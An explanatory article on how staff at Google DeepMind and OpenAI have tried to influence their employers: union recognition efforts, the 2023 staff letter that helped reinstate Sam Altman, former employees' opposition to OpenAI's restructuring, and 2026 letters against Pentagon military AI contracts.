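# Unionisation and staff organising at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

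## Unions, letters and resignations as ways for staff to press a company

Google DeepMind and OpenAI are two of the few frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Google DeepMind is Google's AI research division, based in London, and makes the Gemini models. OpenAI is based in San Francisco and makes ChatGPT. Employees of both have tried to change what their employers build, whom they sell it to and what staff may say about it in public. In London, DeepMind staff are asking Google to recognise two trade unions, mainly because of military uses of AI. OpenAI has no recognised union, and its staff have used open letters, resignations, political donations and challenges to their own contracts.

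### Who controls the two companies

DeepMind began as an independent London start-up in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. It is now a unit of Google, which belongs to Alphabet, a listed holding company. Demis Hassabis, a DeepMind co-founder, moved from chief executive to chairman in August 2026. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the unit and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. A DeepMind researcher who objects to a contract may therefore be arguing with managers who cannot cancel it.

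Pichai answers to a board that shareholders elect, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, can together outvote all the other shareholders. Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten, and Class C shares carry none. Page and Brin own nearly nine-tenths of the Class B shares, which gives Page 27.4% of the total vote and Brin 25.3%, according to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026).

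Alphabet pays its staff in Class C shares, which give them no vote at the annual meeting, however many they hold. Outside investors who can vote have little more influence. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a vendor of company-filings data, reports that all ten shareholder proposals in June 2026 failed, including four explicitly about AI. One of the ten, which asked Alphabet to move to one vote per share, won 31% of the vote. The analysis estimates that support was about 96% excluding Class B shares, assuming all of those were voted against the proposal.

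OpenAI's structure is more unusual. It started in 2015 as a nonprofit, set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and reorganised in October 2025. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This type of company has ordinary shareholders but must also advance a stated mission and consider the interests of everyone it affects. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the stakes at the time of the reorganisation as 26% for the Foundation, roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for current and former employees and other investors.

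Regardless of those percentages, the Foundation has special voting rights that let it alone appoint the company's directors and replace any of them at any time. The Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across the whole organisation, also remains a committee of the Foundation's board. On paper, the charity's directors can therefore overrule the company's management, but the two boards have largely the same members. Under the 2025 plan, every Foundation director except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also took a seat on the company's board, and a second director was to leave the company's board within a year and serve only on the Foundation's. Sam Altman, the chief executive, sits on both boards. The company has a duty to consider its employees' interests, among others, but this does not give employees a board seat or a vote.

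### What a union negotiates, and for whom

In collective bargaining, a union negotiates with an employer on behalf of a whole group of workers, usually over pay, hours and conditions. The group is called the bargaining unit, and it includes people who never joined the union. Union recognition is the employer's acceptance that the union bargains for the group. An employer can recognise a union voluntarily, and in some circumstances the law can require it to.

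Suppose a robotics firm in Leeds employs 120 engineers and 80 sales staff, and 70 of the engineers join a union because they are tired of unpaid calls at night. The firm recognises the union for the engineers, so the bargaining unit is 120 people. The union negotiates £60 for each night on call, which goes to all 120 engineers, including the 50 who didn't join, but not to the sales staff. If the firm had instead insisted on a single unit of all 200 employees, union members would have made up 35% of the unit rather than 58%. This difference is why an employer and a union may argue for months about which staff the unit should cover before they discuss pay.

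A union without recognition can still recruit, advise members and campaign, as the Alphabet Workers Union does in the United States. But it cannot make the employer negotiate.

### Pressure without a union

Staff have other tools, and the price of using them varies a good deal.

An internal petition takes the least effort and risk, because employees can circulate it on the company's own mailing lists without making it public. That privacy also suits management, who can see who signed and acknowledge the petition without acting on it. An open letter puts more pressure on management because customers, journalists and politicians can see it, but so can the signatories' future employers. Organisers sometimes let colleagues sign anonymously, which protects them but means readers have to trust a count they can't check.

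Leaking an internal document to a reporter can put more pressure on a company than a letter with a thousand signatures, because it gives outsiders evidence and not just opinion. It is also riskier, since the leaker has probably broken a confidentiality agreement and may face dismissal or a lawsuit. Leakers have to work nearly alone and cannot step forward to correct a story that misreports the document.

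Someone who resigns in protest gives up a salary and, usually, unvested shares, which the company hands over only if the employee stays long enough. They also lose their place in the meetings where the company makes decisions. Staff can instead keep their jobs and press the company from outside by donating to candidates or committees who might regulate it. Donors give up money and privacy, because US campaign-finance records list the names and employers of all but the smallest donors to federal campaigns.

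Strikers lose their pay for as long as a strike lasts, and a strike by only a few researchers puts little pressure on a company. Some AI staff have discussed a narrower version, the research strike, in which researchers refuse for a time to work on particular models or products. This may cost them less in wages than a full walkout, but their managers know exactly who refused.

### Exit and voice

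The usual terms for these choices, exit and voice, come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, for example by resigning (exit), or stay and try to change it through petitions, letters or collective bargaining (voice). A strike falls in between, since strikers withdraw their work but intend to come back.

Hirschman was most interested in how exit and voice affect each other. One puzzle that prompted his work was why the Nigerian railway kept running badly even though lorries competed with it for freight. Because switching to lorries was easy, the railway lost the customers who cared most about good service and were most likely to complain. Their exit weakened voice, and the railway could operate without their money because the state covered its losses.

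The threat of leaving can also strengthen a complaint. Few people have trained a frontier model, so a lab that loses one of them may wait months for a replacement, and a rival may hire the person who left. The researcher risks fairly little, because other labs are hiring. A manager who knows this will take an objection from such a person more seriously than the same objection from someone easy to replace.

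Google's troubles in 2026 give some idea of how much departures can hurt a company. Axios reported that several leading researchers, including a co-lead of Gemini, had left for competing labs, and that the change in DeepMind's leadership followed a wave of pushback from employees. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, and some anonymous sources inside the company partly blamed low morale. They gave it as one cause among several, so the link between unhappy staff and the delay is plausible but unproven.

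Departures are also hard to interpret. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left after 27 years, just as Hassabis changed jobs, and took several senior colleagues to a new company in which Google is investing. That does not look like a protest. When a less famous researcher joins a rival, management can attribute the move to money, and will often be right. Staff who want to object by leaving have to give their reasons publicly, or threaten to leave and name the change that would keep them.

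### Why technology staff have seldom joined unions

Few technology workers in the United States belong to a union. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026) put the membership rate in computer and mathematical occupations at 3.7%, or 239,000 of 6.5 million people. The rate for all workers was 10.0%, but government employees raise that average, so the private-sector rate of 5.9% is a fairer comparison for staff at a company such as OpenAI.

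| Group, United States, 2025 | Union members | Median weekly pay, all | Union members' pay | Non-union pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | 10.0% | $1,204 | $1,404 | $1,174 |
| Private sector | 5.9% | $1,181 | $1,364 | $1,169 |
| Computer and mathematical occupations | 3.7% | $2,015 | $1,665 | $2,045 |
| Architecture and engineering occupations | 6.4% | $1,930 | $2,083 | $1,921 |
| Education, training and library occupations | 32.5% | $1,250 | $1,483 | $1,130 |

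The pay columns cover full-time workers only, and the 2025 averages leave out October, when a government shutdown stopped the survey. Neither limitation makes much difference, since the rate for computer and mathematical occupations was also 3.7% in 2024.

High pay may partly explain why so few computing staff join unions. They earn about two-thirds more than the typical full-time worker. In most of the economy, a union's simplest promise is higher pay, but union members in computing earn $380 a week less than their non-union colleagues. This gap does not show that unions lower pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that its comparisons leave out many factors that affect earnings, and unionised programmers may simply work for employers who pay less, such as local governments. Still, the gap makes it harder for organisers to recruit by promising higher pay. Other factors must also keep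 membership low, because architects and engineers earn nearly as much as computing staff and join unions at almost twice the rate.

Pay is much higher at the two labs' parent companies, and a good part of it comes in shares. Alphabet's median employee earned $310,826 in 2025, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*. Fortune (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI's share awards averaged $1.5 million per employee that year across a staff of roughly 4,000. Some very large awards at the top probably raise that average. Even so, anyone with a large stake in the company has a reason to want its valuation to rise and to hesitate before signing a letter that might lose it a big customer. Unvested shares also make it expensive to leave.

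Technology workers could also change jobs so easily that, in Hirschman's terms, few bothered to organise a voice when they could exit. The labour writer Eric Blanc (2026), in *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?*, interviewed JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine, who spent years trying to unionise the industry. Tan said technology workers used to have a great deal of individual bargaining power because they were in such demand that anyone who felt badly treated could go elsewhere. Employers kept them with perks, freedom in how they worked and, often, a show of the progressive values staff expected. Redwine recalled that in the late 2010s organisers had to spend much of their time persuading engineers that they were workers at all.

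Both organisers think this changed around 2022. Interest rates rose and companies became less generous. Executives also began to treat their employees' activism as a problem and, in Tan's account, aimed layoffs at groups such as AI ethics and content moderation teams. Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), which carries the same interview, goes further, describing the layoffs as aimed at troublemakers. Tan and Redwine are campaigners with a book to promote, and their account of the executives' motives is an inference. Their claim that the job market weakened is easier to accept, though OpenAI's share awards and rivals' hiring of Google staff suggest that top AI researchers were spared.

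Redwine says that organising fell, despite worse conditions, to perhaps its lowest point in 2024 and early 2025 because people were afraid for their jobs, and that it then picked up again, mostly over AI. Some of the new recruits have no complaint about pay. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) profiled Joshua Carroll, a Google product manager who kept politics out of the office until 2023. Israel's use of Google technology during the war in Gaza changed his mind, and he joined the Tech Workers Coalition, an activist group, to gain some influence over how others used his work.

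Technology workers who organise may find that a strike does their employer little harm. The software staff of the *New York Times* walked out over their contract on the day of a presidential election, when a failure would have hurt the paper most. Turnout was high, but nothing important broke. Tan argues in the interview with Blanc that this is because much of the work at a technology company goes into products that do not exist yet, so stopping it does not reduce current income. A frontier lab may be more vulnerable than a newspaper, because a delay of a few months can put its next model behind a competitor's. But that damage would still build slowly, and strikers would be losing wages from the start.

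Size is the other obstacle. Redwine estimates that winning union recognition across one of the largest cloud-computing companies, which have hundreds of thousands of workers, would take a decade or more. The campaign for recognition at DeepMind is much smaller, in one city and under British law.

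## OpenAI staff and control of the company, 2023 to 2025

In November 2023 OpenAI's employees helped to overturn a decision by the board that controlled the company. They did so in five days and without a union. In April 2025 twelve former employees submitted a court brief to try to influence who would control OpenAI, but the judge refused to accept it.

### From dismissal to reinstatement

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of the OpenAI nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Four directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, who worked at an AI policy research centre; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.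 They also removed Greg Brockman, another co-founder, from the board. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned within hours.

By Saturday night the company's managers were working to bring Altman back. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a memo that OpenAI was "optimistic" about Altman's return, Fortune (2023) reported. On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to the San Francisco office to negotiate, while Murati and other executives pressed the directors to reinstate both men and resign. The directors instead hired Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, to run the company. Dozens of employees announced that they were leaving.

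Early on Monday 20 November, Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, said he had hired Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research group. Staff began circulating a letter to the board the same day. "Your actions have made it obvious that you are incapable of overseeing OpenAI," they wrote. They demanded that all the directors resign and that Altman and Brockman return. They did not commit to leaving if the board refused, but said they "may choose to resign" and join the new group at Microsoft, as quoted in Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. They added that Microsoft had assured them of jobs there, according to CBS News' *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to quit unless Sam Altman is reinstated*.

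The list of signatories grew quickly. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* counted nearly 500 names, about 65% of a staff of roughly 770. Zahn (2023), in *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit*, reported nearly 600 (78%), and South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported more than 700 (91%). By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) noted that the Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee, so the total may be slightly off.

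The directors held out into Tuesday, then agreed to terms overnight, and Altman was chief executive again on Wednesday 22 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became its chairman, and the economist Lawrence Summers also joined the board.

Staff got only part of what they had asked for. D'Angelo stayed on the board, Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back, and Altman agreed to an investigation of his conduct. The investigation concluded in March 2024 that his behaviour "did not mandate removal", and he then rejoined the board.

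### Why the board gave way

The directors had the legal power to do what they did. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of them remove any director without warning or a formal meeting, and employees had no vote. But the directors could not make employees stay. If everyone who signed had left, OpenAI would still have had a famous product and a large contract with Microsoft, but only 23 employees. Shontell (2023) pointed out in *The OpenAI saga is far from over* that the company might be unable to meet its obligations to Microsoft if it lost its staff to Altman.

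A mass resignation is usually hard to organise, because each person has to find a new job and cannot be sure that colleagues will follow. Microsoft removed both problems by offering everyone a place in the same group under the same boss. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, also offered to match the pay and shares of any OpenAI researcher who joined his company, as Abrams and Williams (2023) reported in *OpenAI uprising offers a critical lesson on maintaining employee confidence in leadership*. Leaving had become so easy that the board had to take the staff's complaint seriously, which is an extreme case of Hirschman's point about exit and voice.

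Nadella played down Microsoft's part when he testified in May 2026 at the trial of OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and the company. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and said Microsoft had tried to stabilise OpenAI while preparing to hire its staff if necessary. The distinction can't have meant much to the directors, because an open offer to employ their entire workforce put them under pressure whether or not Nadella demanded anything.

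Murati and other executives also threatened that the executive team would quit unless the directors explained the dismissal or resigned within 30 minutes, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises part of a 2025 biography of Altman by the journalist Keach Hagey.

In sworn testimony in October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever described a meeting between the directors and the executives. The executives said that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that it would be consistent. The staff letter cited a similar remark as a reason to distrust the board.

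A charity that exists to make AI benefit humanity could in principle decide that humanity would be better off without the charity's own company, so Toner's remark is less reckless than it sounds out of context. Microsoft's offer weakened that argument, because if OpenAI had closed, the same people would have continued the work inside an ordinary commercial company with no nonprofit board above them. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but that his answer at the time was "definitely" no.

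By Sutskever's account, the directors also discussed keeping OpenAI running that weekend by merging it with Anthropic, a rival lab whose leaders would have taken charge of both companies. He was unhappy with the idea but recalled the other directors being much more supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

The letter and Microsoft's offer together probably secured Altman's return, since investors and executives had already spent the weekend pressing for it without success. It is hard to say how much the letter contributed, because investors and executives wanted the same outcome and the board did not give in as soon as nearly everyone had signed.

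### Why nearly everyone signed

The directors had misjudged their employees. Sutskever testified that he had not expected staff "to feel strongly either way" about the dismissal.

The first reports described the staff's response as a show of loyalty. Hundreds of employees posted the same sentence on X, "OpenAI is nothing without its people". The letter also complained that the board had given no examples of what Altman had done wrong and had negotiated in bad faith.

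Later testimony suggests that the directors had more evidence than they shared with staff, and had checked it less carefully than they should have. Sutskever had sent D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley a 52-page memo. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever admitted in a deposition that he had not spoken to several of the people named in it, and called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

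The directors felt unable to reveal Murati's role and had counted on her to calm the staff, but she signed the letter instead. Most of the employees defending Altman alongside her presumably did not know that she was a main source of the case against him.

In a video deposition shown to the jury in 2026, McCauley said the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). This account is second-hand and comes from someone who lost her board seat in the dispute. Still, the board had explained almost nothing, so it would be unsurprising if staff accepted the explanation given by the men it had removed.

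Staff also had money at stake because they were about to sell some of their shares to investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was due to close in early December, and nobody had been paid yet. Shontell called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. Hagey said on the podcast network TWiT that employees "were looking at millions of dollars each" and thought their shares would be worthless if Altman left. Thrive went ahead with the purchase after he returned.

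Employees who owned shares had a reason to sign even if they had doubts. Suppose an engineer owns $2 million of OpenAI shares and privately thinks the board was right. If 50 colleagues leave, the company survives and the shares keep most of their value. If 600 leave, the shares are worth very little, and the engineer's best hope of saving them is for Altman to return. Each new signature therefore gave the next person more reason to sign, just as a long enough queue at a bank leads even customers who trust it to withdraw their savings.

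Sutskever, who voted to dismiss Altman on Friday and had signed the letter by Monday, testified that he was not worried about losing his equity. His lawyer would not let him say what his stake was worth. At the time of the letter, Sutskever explained publicly that he had never meant to harm OpenAI and wanted to reunite it.

Shontell wrote that one of the venture capital firms had helped to draft the letter, but did not name the firm or give a source. If that is right, the letter was partly a shareholder campaign under the employees' names.

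Some people signed reluctantly, and many did not want to carry out the threat. In December 2023 Business Insider quoted current and former employees who did not want to work for Microsoft, which they considered bureaucratic, and who expected to lose money by moving. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) and Wccftech relayed the report, in which one former employee called the threat a bluff and others said they had felt pressure to sign. Toner said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. An open letter does not protect dissenters as a union's secret strike ballot can, and by Monday night the 23 who had not signed would have been easy to notice.

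Loyalty, distrust of the board, money and fear all gave staff a reason to sign, so the number of signatures does not show which mattered most. However, few workforces reach 97% agreement on a demand that costs them money.

### Former employees against the restructuring

Former employees joined the next dispute over control of OpenAI, which was about the company's plan to free its business from the nonprofit's control. On 11 April 2025 twelve of them asked the federal court hearing Musk's lawsuit to accept an amicus brief, a submission from people who are not parties to a case. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed the request for them, as Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*. One of the twelve called Altman "a person of low integrity", partly because of the exit agreements that OpenAI had made departing staff sign.

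The former employees argued mainly that giving up the nonprofit's controlling role "would fundamentally violate its mission", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025). They pointed to OpenAI's charter, which commits the company in some circumstances to stop competing with another safety-minded project and start helping it. According to The Decoder, they argued in the brief that shareholders in control of the business would instead have a reason to race to catch up and might cut corners on safety to do so.

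The former employees also said that OpenAI had used its nonprofit structure to recruit people, and that removing the nonprofit's control would betray employees and donors who had relied on it, according to MLex's *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit* (2025). Unlike outside critics, the twelve could describe what OpenAI had told them when they joined.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who was deciding which of Musk's claims could proceed, refused the brief because it made factual assertions and did not help her with the legal issues.

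Goldman (2025) reported that on 23 April nine former employees and more than 20 others signed an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, to intervene. On 5 May OpenAI dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control, saying it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of the two attorneys general. The nonprofit therefore kept its power over the company's directors in the October 2025 reorganisation.

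Twelve days after the open letter, the former employees got the main thing they had asked for, but the timing does not show that they caused it. The attorneys general, who could have blocked the plan, were hearing from many other opponents, and Musk's lawsuit was still going ahead. The former employees may have made the objections more credible, but nothing on the public record shows that either attorney general acted because of them.

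How much control the nonprofit actually kept is also in dispute. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's lawyers paid $1,500 an hour, testified in 2026 that the nonprofit had given up significant value in the 2025 deal without properly assessing what it received. OpenAI's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion, The Mendocino Voice reported. The trial did not settle the question. An advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

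### Whose interests staff power served

In 2023 employees had enormous power, and they used it for an outcome that executives, investors and Microsoft also wanted. They defeated the nonprofit board, whose duty was to put the mission ahead of profit. Employees could honestly believe that they were protecting the mission too. The board had not given them a good reason to think otherwise, and a mass move to Microsoft might have served the public worse than Altman's return. But their letter weakened the one part of OpenAI designed to resist commercial pressure.

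The twelve former employees were defending that part of OpenAI in 2025, and they had far less power because they had already left and could not withdraw their labour. One of them, Rosie Campbell, was working on AI safety at OpenAI when Altman returned. She told the jury in 2026 that she had worried then that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. OpenAI later dissolved her team, which studied the risks of very advanced AI, and another that worked on keeping such systems under human control. Campbell saw no suitable job elsewhere in the company and left at the end of 2024.

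Her departure fits Hirschman's account of the Nigerian railway, which lost the customers most likely to complain. By the time the restructuring was raised, some of the people who cared most about the nonprofit's control could object only from outside. The 2023 letter shows that OpenAI's staff can influence the company when their demand also protects the value of their shares. A demand that would cost the company revenue, such as giving up a military contract, would be a harder test of that influence.

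## Protests at Google and OpenAI against military contracts

In 2018, Google employees persuaded the company to give up a Pentagon contract. They tried again in 2026 alongside OpenAI employees, but both companies signed military contracts anyway.

### Project Maven and the weapons pledge

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, partly to help find targets. About 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's part in it, according to The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract*. Several resigned. Management first defended the work, then chose not to renew the contract, as Beatrice Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

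Google then published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons mainly intended to injure people or to help directly in injuring them, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The principles still allowed other military work, but they gave employees a public standard for judging any new contract. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from DeepMind in 2026, credits the principles with Google's decision later in 2018 to drop its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract.

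Demis Hassabis has said that the terms of DeepMind's 2014 sale to Google ruled out any military or intelligence use of its technology. In 2018 DeepMind and its co-founders pledged not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control. Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist, signed the same pledge.

Google removed its list of forbidden applications on 4 February 2025, in an update that Hassabis co-wrote. The new principles refer instead to human oversight, international law and human rights. Hassabis later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner calls this plainly untrue in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. Hassabis may have meant that Google would keep making the same decisions, but employees could no longer point to a sentence in the principles that a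 weapons contract would violate.

### Project Nimbus and the 2024 letter

While the pledge was in force, Google was already selling technology to a foreign military through Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the users include Israel's armed forces and leading weapons manufacturers. In 2024 Google fired 28 employees who had protested against the contract.

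In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind staff, about 5% of the workforce, signed an internal letter asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations. They wanted managers to investigate whether armed forces and weapons makers were using Google's cloud services, cut off any that were, and set up a body to prevent such use in future. *Time* magazine revealed the letter that August and reported that employees had received no meaningful response.

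The signatories had noticed that a promise by DeepMind's founders offers little protection unless Google Cloud keeps it too, because DeepMind builds the models but Google Cloud sells access to them.

### The Pentagon's demand and the joint letter

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was pressing AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models, including in classified work. Anthropic already had a contract and insisted on keeping two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, as Weinger (2026) explains in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to drop them.

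Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk, told the military to stop using its products within six months and tried to make defence contractors do the same. Anthropic sued. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation, but in September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second, made under a different law. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that a model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and make a military operation fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

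Employees at Google and OpenAI published a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", in the last days before the deadline. They asked their leaders to "stand together" and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) reports that the letter's site showed 573 signatures from current Google employees and 93 from OpenAI employees on 28 February. The organisers confirmed that signatories worked at the two companies but let them withhold their names from the public.

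Press counts of the open letter's signatures vary mainly because people kept signing. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 on 27 February, and Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 by 10 March. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later reported almost 1,000.

The 93 OpenAI employees who signed in 2026 made up about 2% of the company's staff, compared with the 97% who had signed the letter calling for Altman's return. Nobody offered the 2026 signatories anything in return for turning down a government customer.

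The employees' managers could also claim to have met their demand, because the employees had named two uses they opposed but had not said what contract language would prevent them. OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline and announced that the deal protected the same red lines.

### OpenAI's contract and its changes

OpenAI published part of the contract on 28 February in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes". It forbids using them to independently direct autonomous weapons, but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The original surveillance clause forbade "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information and also referred to existing law.

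This wording mostly repeats limits that already applied. The department writes some of those limits itself, including the directive on autonomous weapons that the contract cites. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published text gives some support for this on weapons, because it cites the directive by its date, January 2023. It has no general statement that the other rules apply only in their current form.

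OpenAI's defence relies at least as much on technical control. The models run only in the cloud, with safety filters that OpenAI operates and can update, and OpenAI staff with security clearances help to oversee their use. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device, which the agreement does not provide. That seems right for a drone that has to act without a connection, but the argument is less reassuring about a model in a data centre that recommends targets to someone with a few seconds to approve each one.

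OpenAI argued that the armed forces need strong models because potential adversaries are adopting AI too. It said it wanted to calm the dispute between the government and the labs, and that it had asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms and had told the government it should not designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

Critics attacked the surveillance clause because US agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers and use an AI model to combine it into a detailed picture of someone's life. On 2 March OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance that explicitly covers commercially purchased data. It also said intelligence agencies within the department, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic".

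Employees had objected, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics, left over the controversy. Customers were protesting too. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that people uninstalled ChatGPT at nearly four times the usual rate, and that Anthropic's Claude became the most downloaded app in the country for a while. Because both groups complained over the same few days, nobody outside the company can say which of them influenced Altman. The additions also dealt only with surveillance and left the weapons clause unchanged.

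Six months later, a lawsuit for government records raised doubts about how much of the arrangement the public had seen. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, described a contract document for a military version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this was an early draft and that it had rejected the phrase. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The Pentagon has since said that none of its current contracts with OpenAI includes the phrase.

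### The court brief and the letter to Pichai

In March a group of Google and OpenAI employees also filed an amicus brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit, signing in a personal capacity. Turner counted eighteen signatories from Google DeepMind. Dean, a senior Google executive, also signed, though Google itself had not publicly taken a side.

The brief seems to have unexpectedly made some Pentagon officials warier of Google. The *New York Times*, as quoted by Turner, reported on 18 March that some officials hesitated to rely on the company because it had dropped Maven after staff protests. The signatures on the brief added to their worry that Google might back out again. Employees had therefore made Google a less attractive supplier, at least for a few weeks, without persuading its managers.

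By late April Google was also close to a classified contract. On Monday 27 April employees sent Sundar Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon, a much simpler request than the joint letter's. News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*, a reprint of a *Washington Post* story, reported that the *Post* had seen a copy with more than 600 signatures, many from DeepMind. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reported that more than 20 directors and vice-presidents had signed, and gave a total of more than 580 signatures, apparently from an earlier count.

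The signatories mainly argued that Google couldn't oversee classified work. Classified networks have no connection to Google's own systems, so the company can't see what the military asks its models to do, and any promise about how the Pentagon will use them depends on trust. Turning down all classified work would have avoided the problem, but it would also have ruled out harmless uses. Turner signed the letter but disagreed with where it set the limit.

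Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. that same Monday, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). Google did not announce it internally, according to Turner, who learned of it late at night from a group chat. A week later, an anonymous DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that the letter had reached about 1,000 signatures but that many colleagues still had not heard of the contract.

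### How the terms compare

Google has not published its contract. The Information, a news site, obtained some of the wording, and eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* and other outlets quote it.

| | OpenAI, from the text it published | Google, from reports of the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
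| Domestic surveillance | Bans intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |
| Autonomous weapons | Bans independent control of weapons where existing rules require a human | "Should not be used for" them, or for selecting targets, without appropriate human oversight |
| Safety filters | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" | Google must help to change them at the government's request |
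| Control over use | OpenAI says it can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms | Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions |

The difference between "shall not" and "should not" matters a great deal in a contract. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Beatrice Nolan that OpenAI appeared to have some contractual guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance and that Google had none. On his reading, Google would have to remove any filter that stopped the government from doing something lawful. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the evidence available.

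Bullock cautioned that OpenAI has published only part of its contract and that other parts may undermine the guarantee. The ranking of the two deals therefore depends on which clauses OpenAI published and which a source leaked.

Google has defended the deal only briefly in public. The Decoder reported that a spokesperson called it an extension of a November agreement and said the company still believed that AI should not carry out domestic mass surveillance, or control autonomous weapons, without appropriate human oversight. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended military work in a memo to staff. According to Beatrice Nolan, Google told employees that it "proudly" works with the US armed forces and would continue to do so. Google could also point to its competitors, since on 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies that had agreed to supply AI for classified networks.

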